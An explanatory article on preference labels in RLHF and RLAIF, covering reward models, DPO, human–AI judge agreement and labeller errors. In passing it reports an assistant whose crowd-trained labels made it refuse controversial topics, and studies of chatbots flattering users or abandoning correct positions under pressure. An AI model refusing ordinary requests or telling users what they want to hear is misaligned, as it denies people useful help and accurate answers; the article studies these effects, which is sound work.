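# Where human and AI preference labels disagree: error types, quality gaps and their effect on learned model behaviour

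## How do preference labels become a reward model?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better. Companies that build chatbots collect thousands of these labels and use them late in training, once a language model can already write fluent text, to steer it towards responses people prefer. The labellers were originally people, but many are now language models, which label faster and for far less money but do not always choose the same response as people do. How much these disagreements matter depends on the training steps between the label and the finished chatbot.

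In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, requested from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT in February 2025. Poem A rhymes neatly and follows a fish who finds wonders in a small round bowl. Poem B is looser, and its joke is that a goldfish has three seconds of memory, so every lap of the bowl feels new. There is no correct answer to which poem is better, and Lambert's point is that developers use preferences in this situation. A program can check a sum, but no comparable check exists for a poem or a tone of voice. Picking the better of two poems is also much easier than writing a good one.

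The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into three steps: collect preferences, train a reward model on them, then train the policy against the reward model. The reward model gives any response a numerical score. The policy is the language model whose responses the developers want to improve. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or RLAIF when the feedback comes from an AI.

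### Where the labels come from

The oldest source of preference labels is paid people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that partly measured how well they spotted harmful text. The contractors followed written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. To speed up the work, each contractor ranked four to nine responses at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Only one contractor judged most comparisons, because a second opinion would have cost more.

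The labelling interface also affects the label. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a person torn between two responses had to favour one, whereas the public comparison site Arena lets people declare a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then discards how strongly a response was preferred and trains only on which one won.

A strong general model with a suitable prompt can do the contractor's job, and is then called an AI judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used Google's PaLM 2 with no special training for the task. The prompt gives instructions, sometimes worked examples, and then the two candidates, and ends where the answer should go. The researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text. Because the order of the candidates can sway the choice, especially in smaller models,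 they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives poem A 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is 70% for A. Unlike a contractor's click, this label records how close the choice was. Lee and colleagues also tried having the model write out its reasons before choosing, which has since become the more common method, according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

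The third source sits between these two. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, split in two a public set of about 100,000 response pairs that crowd workers had labelled for Anthropic. They used one part, with its human labels, to train a weak model, which in their main experiment had only 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They hid the human labels on the other part and had the weak model supply new ones. The weak model scores each response by how much more likely its training on human labels has made that response, then labels the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, regardless of the margin.

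An AI judge's preferences come from its general training and the instructions in its prompt. Tao and Li's small model learns its preferences for this task from a particular group of crowd workers, and could pick up their good and bad habits. A later section covers whether labels from such a small model are any good.

### From labels to scores

Most reward models start as language models. Ouyang and colleagues took one already trained on human-written demonstrations, removed the last layer, which predicts words, and had the network output a single number instead. Training then adjusts the network so that its numbers fit the labels.

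The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two poems. The formula assumes that

P(labeller prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose poem A scores 1.7 and poem B scores 0.7. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^-1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.7 and 100.7 would also give 73%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the gap in their points.

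Training then minimises a loss, a number that is large when the predictions fit the labels badly. For each pair it is

loss = −log P(labeller prefers the response that the label marks as better)

and the reward model's loss is the average over all pairs. With the scores above, a label for A costs 0.31 and a label for B costs 1.31. Calculus gives the strength of the correction as well. A label for A pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27, the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, while a label for B pushes them together with a force of 0.73. So a label that contradicts the current scores pulls nearly three times as hard as one that confirms them. The arithmetic is the same whether the contradiction is a useful correction or a contractor who clicked on the wrong poem.

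If 100 people compared the poems and 73 chose A, the pushes would balance at a score difference of almost exactly 1. In that sense the reward model can handle disagreement, because the score difference reflects how lopsided the vote was. But hardly any pair gets 100 votes. With one label per pair, the reward model has to estimate the split from labels on similar pairs, and whatever those labels have in common, such as a preference for rhyme, ends up in the score.

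In the formula, the predicted chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the difference in scores grows, but real people still make mistakes when the answer is obvious. To allow for this, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%. The InstructGPT loss does not include this assumption.

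### From scores to a policy

Now the policy writes goldfish poems, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring poems likelier. Left alone, this tends to go wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and the policy may collapse into producing one high-scoring answer over and over. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

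r(response) − β × log[ π(response) / π₀(response) ]

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets how much straying costs. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With β at 0.1, a poem that has become 20 times likelier than it was at the start pays a penalty of about 0.3.

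The exact solution to this trade-off multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. For the two poems, where A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the odds of writing A rather than B rise by a factor of 2.7 if β is 1 and about 22,000 if β is 0.1. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction, so a preference that 27 people in 100 did not share can become close to a rule.

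Rafailov and colleagues ran that solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores must also follow from the policy, and rearranging gives

r(response) = β × log[ π(response) / π₀(response) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both poems answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a formula with no reward model in it:

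loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here the label favours A, and σ is the logistic function, which turned a difference of 1 into 73% earlier. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). It trains the policy directly on a fixed set of labelled pairs, raising the probability of A relative to B, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the opposite order to the label. The policy does not need to write any new poems during training.

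DPO skips training a separate reward model but keeps the labels and the Bradley–Terry assumption about them, so bad labels still affect the final model, and more directly. The first term of the rearranged formula is also the score that Tao and Li's small model uses to label pairs. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, call this score an implicit reward and say that such scores generally rank responses less well than a dedicated reward model.

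### How AI labels came in

Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and pick the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. Other researchers extended the method to language by using it for summarising text, and InstructGPT then applied it to requests of every kind.

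In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train an assistant that was harmless but still useful. In their earlier work, crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful questions, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. The researchers also disliked how opaque human labels were, since nobody can read tens of thousands of them and summarise what they reward. They wanted to use a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, that people could read and understand.

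Their method has two stages. In the first, a model that people had trained only to be helpful answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites the answer. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model produces two responses to each provocative prompt, and another language model chooses between them in a multiple-choice question that includes a randomly drawn principle. There were 16 principles. One begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", followed by an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.

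This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers kept 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets, so the first well-known use of AI labels combined them with human ones. People also wrote the principles and a few worked examples, though the researchers admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

When the judging model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them drifted towards extreme responses. The fix was to clamp every label to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label sets a target score difference of only 0.4, however confident the judge was.

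Unlike Bai and colleagues, Lee and colleagues tested human against AI labels on equal terms. They used AI labels for entire tasks, including helpfulness and summarising, and found that human evaluators liked the resulting policies about as well as those trained on human labels.

### Who labels now

Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI label costs less than one cent. Largely because of this difference, many teams without a large budget no longer collect human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a public training recipe from September, uses an existing open reward model without paying for new annotation. It uses the prompts from Anthropic's crowd-worker dataset, but the workers' choices play no part in training the policy.

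Larger developers mix human and AI preference labels. Nvidia's Nemotron models draw on human preference data from the contractor Scale AI and feedback from language models. Since late 2024, AI judges have also scored single responses, rather than comparing pairs, against a rubric, which is a checklist written for the individual prompt. The score serves as the reward. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably. It is hard to know how much weight to give the laboratories' view, because they publish little about their data. They may be paying for something that the academic tests do not measure, or they may be paying out of habit.

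Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have a lot of bias. Bias has to be measured against a reference, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses human preferences. It counts an AI judge as biased wherever its probability of preferring a response differs from the human probability. This definition is mathematically convenient, but under it human labels cannot be biased.

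### What a label can be wrong about

A label can be wrong about the facts. Poem B relies on the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, but they remember things for months. This need not matter in a poem. If the prompt had asked for advice for a new goldfish owner, though, a label that favoured a response repeating the myth over one that was accurate and otherwise as good would be a mistake, and anyone could show this by looking up the fact.

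A label can also be wrong about what the labeller would choose after careful thought. Someone working quickly might pick poem A for its tidy rhymes, then read both again and decide that B has the better idea. The first choice is then wrong by the labeller's own later judgement, not by any outside fact. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour shows, from ideal preferences, roughly what they would want if they were well informed and reasoning clearly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists ways revealed preferences can fall short of ideal ones: a choice may rest on bad information, harm the person who makes it, or merely reflect what that person has got used to. This standard is hard to apply to a dataset of quick clicks, because the dataset doesn't record what labellers would have chosen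 after careful thought.

Finally, a label can be wrong about what the intended users want. A parent choosing bedtime reading may prefer A and the editor of a poetry magazine may prefer B, but a contractor who sees only the prompt has to guess which of them is asking. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, had not written the prompts, could not see what the responses were for, and followed instructions that reflected the researchers' own preferences. Anthropic's evasive assistant is another example. The crowd workers followed their instructions when they marked a canned refusal as the more harmless reply. For later tests, the researchers told evaluators to favour a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and this often changed which response counted as better.

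Any comparison of human and AI labels therefore depends on which of these the researchers took as the standard. Lee and colleagues, for instance, score their AI judge by how often it matches the human label. If the contractor chose A in haste and the judge chose B, this measure counts the disagreement as the judge's error.

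## How often do human and AI labels disagree, and how is it measured?

In studies from 2026, AI judges gave the same label as people on between just under half and about nine in ten of the items. The rate varies partly because some judges are better than others, but it also depends on which people gave the human labels, whether they could declare a tie, and how the researchers put the question to the judge.

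### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same response. If a contractor and an AI judge make the same choice on 70 of 100 pairs, their agreement rate is 70%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two labellers choosing at random would agree on about 50.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck. Write p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance alone would give. Then

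κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is how far the labellers' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. The chance term, pₑ, depends on how often each labeller picks each option. If the contractor and the judge each choose the first poem half the time, they will both choose it by luck on 25% of pairs and both choose the second on another 25%. So pₑ is 0.5, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *DeepSurvey* (2026), a paper on automated literature reviews, reports an average kappa of 0.65 between its AI judge and human experts, who reached 0.70 among themselves.

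Real labels are rarely split evenly between the two options. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026), two quality-assurance specialists at a Korean company compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers to questions about medical checkups. They agreed on 110 pairs, or 92%. One preferred the newer version of the chatbot 80 times and the other 82 times. At those rates, they would have agreed on 56% of pairs by chance, so kappa is 0.81.

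When most labels are the same, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. If two labellers each pick option A 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had AI judges score the answers for medical safety. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same score to 89.6% of answers, but their kappa was 0.47 because nearly every answer got the same score. A low kappa can therefore result from material with little variety, so the raw percentage is worth reporting too.

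Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, asked two language-technology researchers to rank research proposals on ten topics, with ties allowed, and turned the rankings into pairwise preferences. The two researchers gave the same verdict on 44% of comparisons and named opposite winners on 10%. On the remaining 46%, one judged the proposals tied and the other picked a winner. Their agreement rate is 44% if those mixed cases count as disagreements and 90% if they count as agreements.

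### Why agreement cannot show who is right

Suppose every pair has a correct answer, people choose it on 80% of pairs and the AI judge on 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and they agree on these pairs too because there are only two options. Their agreement rate is therefore 74%.

A developer who treated the human labels as correct would conclude that the judge was right 74% of the time, even though it makes half as many mistakes as the people do. On this measure, a perfect judge would score 80%, and a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the people would score 100%.

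The 74% figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent of people's errors. With the same two accuracies, agreement could be as low as 70% if the judge and the people never erred on the same pair, or as high as 90% if the judge erred only where people did.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to undo the distortion when the human error rate is known and the errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. If people and judge are equally error-prone whichever response is better, the correction reduces to

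judge's accuracy = (agreement − human error rate) / (1 − 2 × human error rate)

which here gives (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90. The formula breaks down as human labels approach coin tosses, because the bottom of the fraction goes to zero. The independence assumption is also doubtful for models that learned from human writing, and sometimes from human preference labels.

A rougher safeguard is to measure how well people agree with one another. Two people who are each right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, agree on 68%. The judge's 74% is higher, but the comparison is fair only if the judge and the people are compared against the same kind of label. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that its judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but cautions that the judges had an easier target, the majority vote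 of several people. With the same 80% accuracy and independent errors as above, the majority of three people is right on about 90% of pairs, and a fourth person would agree with it on 74%. A judge could therefore match the majority on 74% of pairs and be no more accurate than any one of the people.

Wrong labels can make an AI judge look much less accurate than it is. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 240 answers from HaluEval, a public dataset that marks whether an answer is supported by the evidence supplied with it. By the dataset's labels, GPT-6 made 32 mistakes. A member of the team then rechecked the disputed items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, and only 4 mistakes remained, which raised GPT-6's accuracy from 87% to 98%. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the recheck mainly covered items where GPT-6 or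 a second judge disagreed with the label, so it could not catch many cases where GPT-6's verdict matched a wrong label.

### Which people gave the labels

Researchers often report that an AI judge agrees with "humans" without saying much about who those humans were. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much the choice of annotators matters, using MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 response pairs from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each pair on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle.

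The two experts labelling each pair disagreed half the time. With only two people in each group, a split leaves no majority, so the group's label depends on the rule used to resolve it. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Even there, the experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of pairs. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

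Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, since pairs on which each group is unanimous are probably easier to judge. On the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how split votes are counted. Counting every split as a tie removes most of the conflicts and gives the low figure. The share reaches 29.8% when a split counts as a win for the first response whenever either person chose it. A second dataset, MT-Bench, has labels from both its creators and the experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

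Jha then had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs. All three sided more with the crowd workers.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

The first judge agreed with crowd workers 54% of the time and with experts 47% of the time, so its measured agreement with humans depended on which group did the labelling. Both percentages are low partly because a tie counts as a third option.

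The evidence that the judges lean towards the crowd is weaker than the evidence that the two human groups disagree. The figures in the table cover only pairs on which the judge gave a consistent answer in both orders. Across all pairs, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the three judges the margin of error reaches zero. Jha first suggested that noise in the judges' answers was masking a larger effect. If so, the most consistent judge should have leaned most towards the crowd, but it leaned least. The judges may instead lean this way because they were trained on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this because the origin of their training data is unknown.

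### Why the ranking of six models did not move

Jha also ranked the six models in MultiPref by how often they won, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd workers'. The two rankings were identical. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench.

A ranking averages over many pairs of responses, so when experts and crowd workers pick opposite winners, each model's gains and losses mostly cancel out. In MultiPref, the remaining shifts in the models' win rates ranged from a 2.1-point drop to a 2.8-point rise. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while the gaps from one model to the next were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the two models separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping, though they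 did not.

When more models share the same range of win rates, the gaps between them shrink but the shifts stay the same size. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of six evenly spaced models changes place. With ten models, the gaps fall to 2.2 points and the chance rises to 86%. With twenty, a change is practically certain. Resampling the real MultiPref pairs also gave 28% for six models, which Jha finds reassuring. The match may be partly luck, since the real models were not evenly spaced and the closest two alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Still, public rankings often list dozens of models, many less than a point apart, so the choice of labellers could easily decide which model comes first.

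Averaging also doesn't help anyone who uses the labels one at a time. Jha expects this to harm reward-model training, but did not test it.

### How the question changes the answer

In an order swap, the judge sees the same pair twice, with the responses in opposite positions. Jha's three judges reversed their choice on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. These rates are far larger than the gap of a few points between experts and crowd workers.

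Stronger judges are much more consistent when the order of the responses is swapped. Li and colleagues tested this on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding and in which one response is objectively correct. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 0.9% of the pairs. The older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini contradicted itself on more than a quarter of them, picking whichever response came first in 83 pairs and whichever came second in 16. The material probably matters too, since MultiPref includes many pairs that even experts cannot agree on. Nobody has published a swap test of GPT-6 on those pairs.

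A judge's stated confidence does not always predict reversals. All of GPT-6's reversals were on pairs where it had stated a confidence below 90%, but about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on pairs where it had stated 90% or above.

The position that AI judges favour varies by model. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, found that their judges tended to prefer the second response. The bias was most extreme when Llama 3.1 70B chose between summaries of Reddit posts. It matched the human label on 94% of pairs when the summary that people preferred came second, and on 28% when it came first. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, stops such a judge from favouring one position, but the result does not show which summary is better if the judge was mostly responding to position.

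Some AI judges also change their verdict when given the same pair again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the judge's most common verdict. In the worst case 56% did, which is possible because ties were allowed. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so the position effect accounts for part of this variation. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the most common verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Both models are now old, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs whose responses were similar in quality.

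The format in which an AI judge answers can change its labels. Jha asked one judge to label 500 pairs twice, with the same prompt and settings but a different answer format. In one version the judge gave its choice in JSON, a structured format that surrounds the answer with a field name and punctuation, and in the other it gave only a digit. The two versions agreed on 47.2% of pairs. Switches between the two responses went mostly in one direction, with 146 pairs moving from the first response to the second and only 3 moving the other way.

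Jha traced most of this to the text around the answer. A language model generates each piece of text based on what comes before it, and the digit comes after the opening of the JSON block. When Jha supplied that opening and read the judge's next choice directly, agreement with the original JSON labels rose to 94.6%. This result comes from only one judge, but an effect that large could outweigh most of the differences reported in this section, and papers seldom report the output format.

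### Scores or choices

A researcher can ask the judge which response is better, or have it score each response separately and prefer the one with the higher score. He et al. compared the two methods with ten judges on 1,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three datasets. One dataset contains summaries of Reddit posts, and the other two are Anthropic's crowd-worker comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The figures below are rates of agreement with the human label, with scoring first and direct choice second.

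| AI judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76% / 73% | 74% / 74% | 79% / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% / 73% | 74% / 68% | 82% / 60% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75% / 71% | 73% / 71% | 74% / 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% / 68% | 72% / 67% | 74% / 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% / 65% | 68% / 67% | 70% / 64% |

Scoring performed best for every judge on every dataset, though its lead for GPT-4 on helpfulness was a small fraction of a point. On harmlessness, GPT-4 went from little better than chance to 79%.

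He and colleagues suggest that direct choice is harder because the judge has to read a longer prompt containing both responses. Prompt length can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4 also read two responses in the helpfulness test and lost almost nothing there. How equal scores are handled may matter too. Two responses that both get 8 out of 10 yield no preference, and leaving such pairs out would make the scoring method look better than it is, because they are likely to be the hardest.

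Ma and colleagues instead used direct comparison, because earlier studies had found that judges agree with people more closely that way. These findings conflict and all come from older models, so neither method is a safe default. It makes sense to try both on a sample of the actual task.

A forced choice also hides how close the decision was. In Yagubyan's experiment, both judges picked winners even though the average scores they gave the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

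### Current judges and their human baselines

The table gives recent results for widely used models, each next to the level of agreement among people on similar material. It adds two studies. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, asked people and AI judges whether a chatbot's reply broke rules against behaviour such as flattery or pretending to be human. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared how AI judges and experts assessed suggestions for improving interface design.

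| Study | AI judge | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, health answers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 90%, κ 0.78 | 92%, κ 0.81 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84–89%, κ 0.64–0.75 | |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 78–80%, κ 0.51–0.56 | |
| Ma and colleagues, research proposals, ties allowed | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 | 64–65% | 44% |
| Huang and colleagues, yes or no on single replies | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82%, κ 0.65 | 87%, κ 0.73 |
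| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79%, κ 0.59 | |
| | GPT-5.4 | 72%, κ 0.44 | |
| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* | GPT-5.5 | κ 0.59 | κ 0.72 |
| | GPT-5.4 | κ 0.48 | |

In three of the four studies, people agreed with each other more than any AI judge agreed with them. In the health study, the best judge came within two points of the human agreement rate, while the weakest current models were well below it. The interface study compared its judges with the experts' majority vote, which should have raised the judges' agreement rates, but they were still lower than the human rate.

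All of these studies are small. Kim and colleagues had two evaluators, who worked for the same company, had no medical training and followed the same one-page guideline, all of which could raise their agreement with each other. The evaluators also compared answers side by side, whereas the judges' preferences came mostly from scoring each answer separately. The study by Ma and colleagues is the exception in the table, but it had only two researchers and ten topics, so it is hard to say whether the judges captured the human view better than either researcher did. If one of the two declared more ties, that alone could have lowered the human baseline.

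Agreement also varies widely with the kind of judgement, which averages don't show. In the study by Huang and colleagues, when judging whether the chatbot had flattered the user, two people agreed on 90% of replies, while the three AI judges agreed with people on only 65–70%. On whether the chatbot used artificially human speech, people agreed with each other on 75% of replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them on about 83%.

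Low agreement between an AI judge and people may just mean that the question is hard. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether chatbots abandon a correct position when a user argues against it. On the same 30 items, the judge's kappa with people was between 0.41 and 0.47, while people's kappa with each other was 0.40.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that human and AI labels disagreed more often on replies where two AI judges also disagreed with each other. The study used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether chatbots had given in to pressure from users, and three people then labelled a sample of the replies. Where the two judges agreed, the human majority gave the same answer in 118 of 120 cases. On 60 replies where the judges split, the human majority sided with Claude 29 times and with GPT 27 times. The three people also agreed with each other less on these replies,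 with a kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.79 for the whole sample. The labels were yes-or-no judgements rather than preferences, and the two AI judges agreed on more than 95% of all replies.

Agreement between AI judges is less informative when they share a taste that people lack. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot responses that contained advertising, with ties allowed. The best single AI judge matched their labels about 48–50% of the time, depending on the test, and a majority vote of eight judges did no better. If the judges' errors had been random and independent, the vote should have cancelled many of them. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did better than the vote after DPO training on human preferences for this task. The larger judges seem to have missed something that the human labels contained.

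## What do human labellers get wrong?

Human labellers miss many factual errors, especially in confident prose, and in some settings they prefer responses that agree with a user who is wrong. Because agreement rates don't measure correctness, the useful studies check human labels against a more reliable reference, such as a careful second annotation or claims the researchers already know to be true or false.

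### How little a factual error costs

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tried to work out which faults lower a response's rating. They collected 900 responses to three kinds of request: summarise a news article, describe a product, or explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written reference answers. One group of crowd workers scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes or no to whether it contained each of ten errors:

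- **Factuality:** it makes a false statement about the world.
- **Inconsistency:** it misrepresents something in the request, such as the article it is summarising.
- **Contradiction:** it contradicts itself.
- **Relevance:** it wanders off topic.
- **Formatting:** it ignores a requested format or length.
- **Refusal:** it declines a reasonable request.
- **Repetition:** it repeats itself.
- **Scope:** it poses as a person or offers to do things a chatbot cannot do.
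- **Fluency:** it has mistakes in grammar or spelling.
- **Harmfulness:** it is unsafe or likely to offend.

The researchers kept the groups separate because someone who has just hunted for errors will probably mark a response down for them. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the score from the ten errors and gives no weight to those that add little to the prediction. Each weight estimates how much an error lowers the score. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less. Four kinds of error got no weight, but they were also the rarest, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to harmful text.

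Raters may have noticed the false statements and forgiven them, or they may have missed them. The regression can't separate these explanations, because crowd workers also marked the errors. If they missed most of the false statements, many responses marked as accurate were not, and the regression would underestimate how much factual errors lower ratings. Refusals don't have this problem because they are easy to spot. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, the workers reached 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors.

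Inattention explains little of this. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt, and workers rated these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time. The workers marking errors also judged the misplaced responses to be less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the prompt. Workers seem more likely to report other faults in a response that looks bad at first glance.

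### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions about style. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Another asked for caution and uncertainty, and two more varied the complexity of the language. The crowd workers saw the responses but not the instructions. Because a change of style might change how many errors a response actually contains, the researchers also checked 300 responses themselves.

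The table gives the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

With no style instruction, the crowd workers reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did, and with the assertive instruction, about a tenth as often. Inconsistencies followed the same pattern, with the crowd workers finding them in 2.6% of assertive responses and the researchers in 19.3%.

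The researchers' figures rest on about 60 responses per style, or fewer once refusals are removed. The rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is therefore roughly two responses, too few to conclude that assertive responses contained more errors. But the crowd workers' figure comes from a larger sample, and it halved with no sign that the real number of errors had fallen. Although the researchers knew what they were testing and admit that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, they would have had to mark far too many errors to produce a fivefold gap.

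Difficult vocabulary did not have the same effect. Crowd workers found factual errors in 4.4% of the responses that used it, almost exactly the same rate as in ordinary responses.

A third group of workers rated how assertive each response sounded, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Raters may reward confidence, but being good may also make an answer sound more confident. Completeness could also raise both ratings.

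Responses written under hidden instructions to be assertive scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and those written under instructions to be cautious scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lowered scores more than any other error in the first experiment. Some of the apparent penalty for sounding unsure was therefore probably due to refusals.

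### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs that labellers reward sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's crowd-worker dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the human choice:

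P(labeller prefers A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight the model learned for that feature, and σ is again the logistic function.

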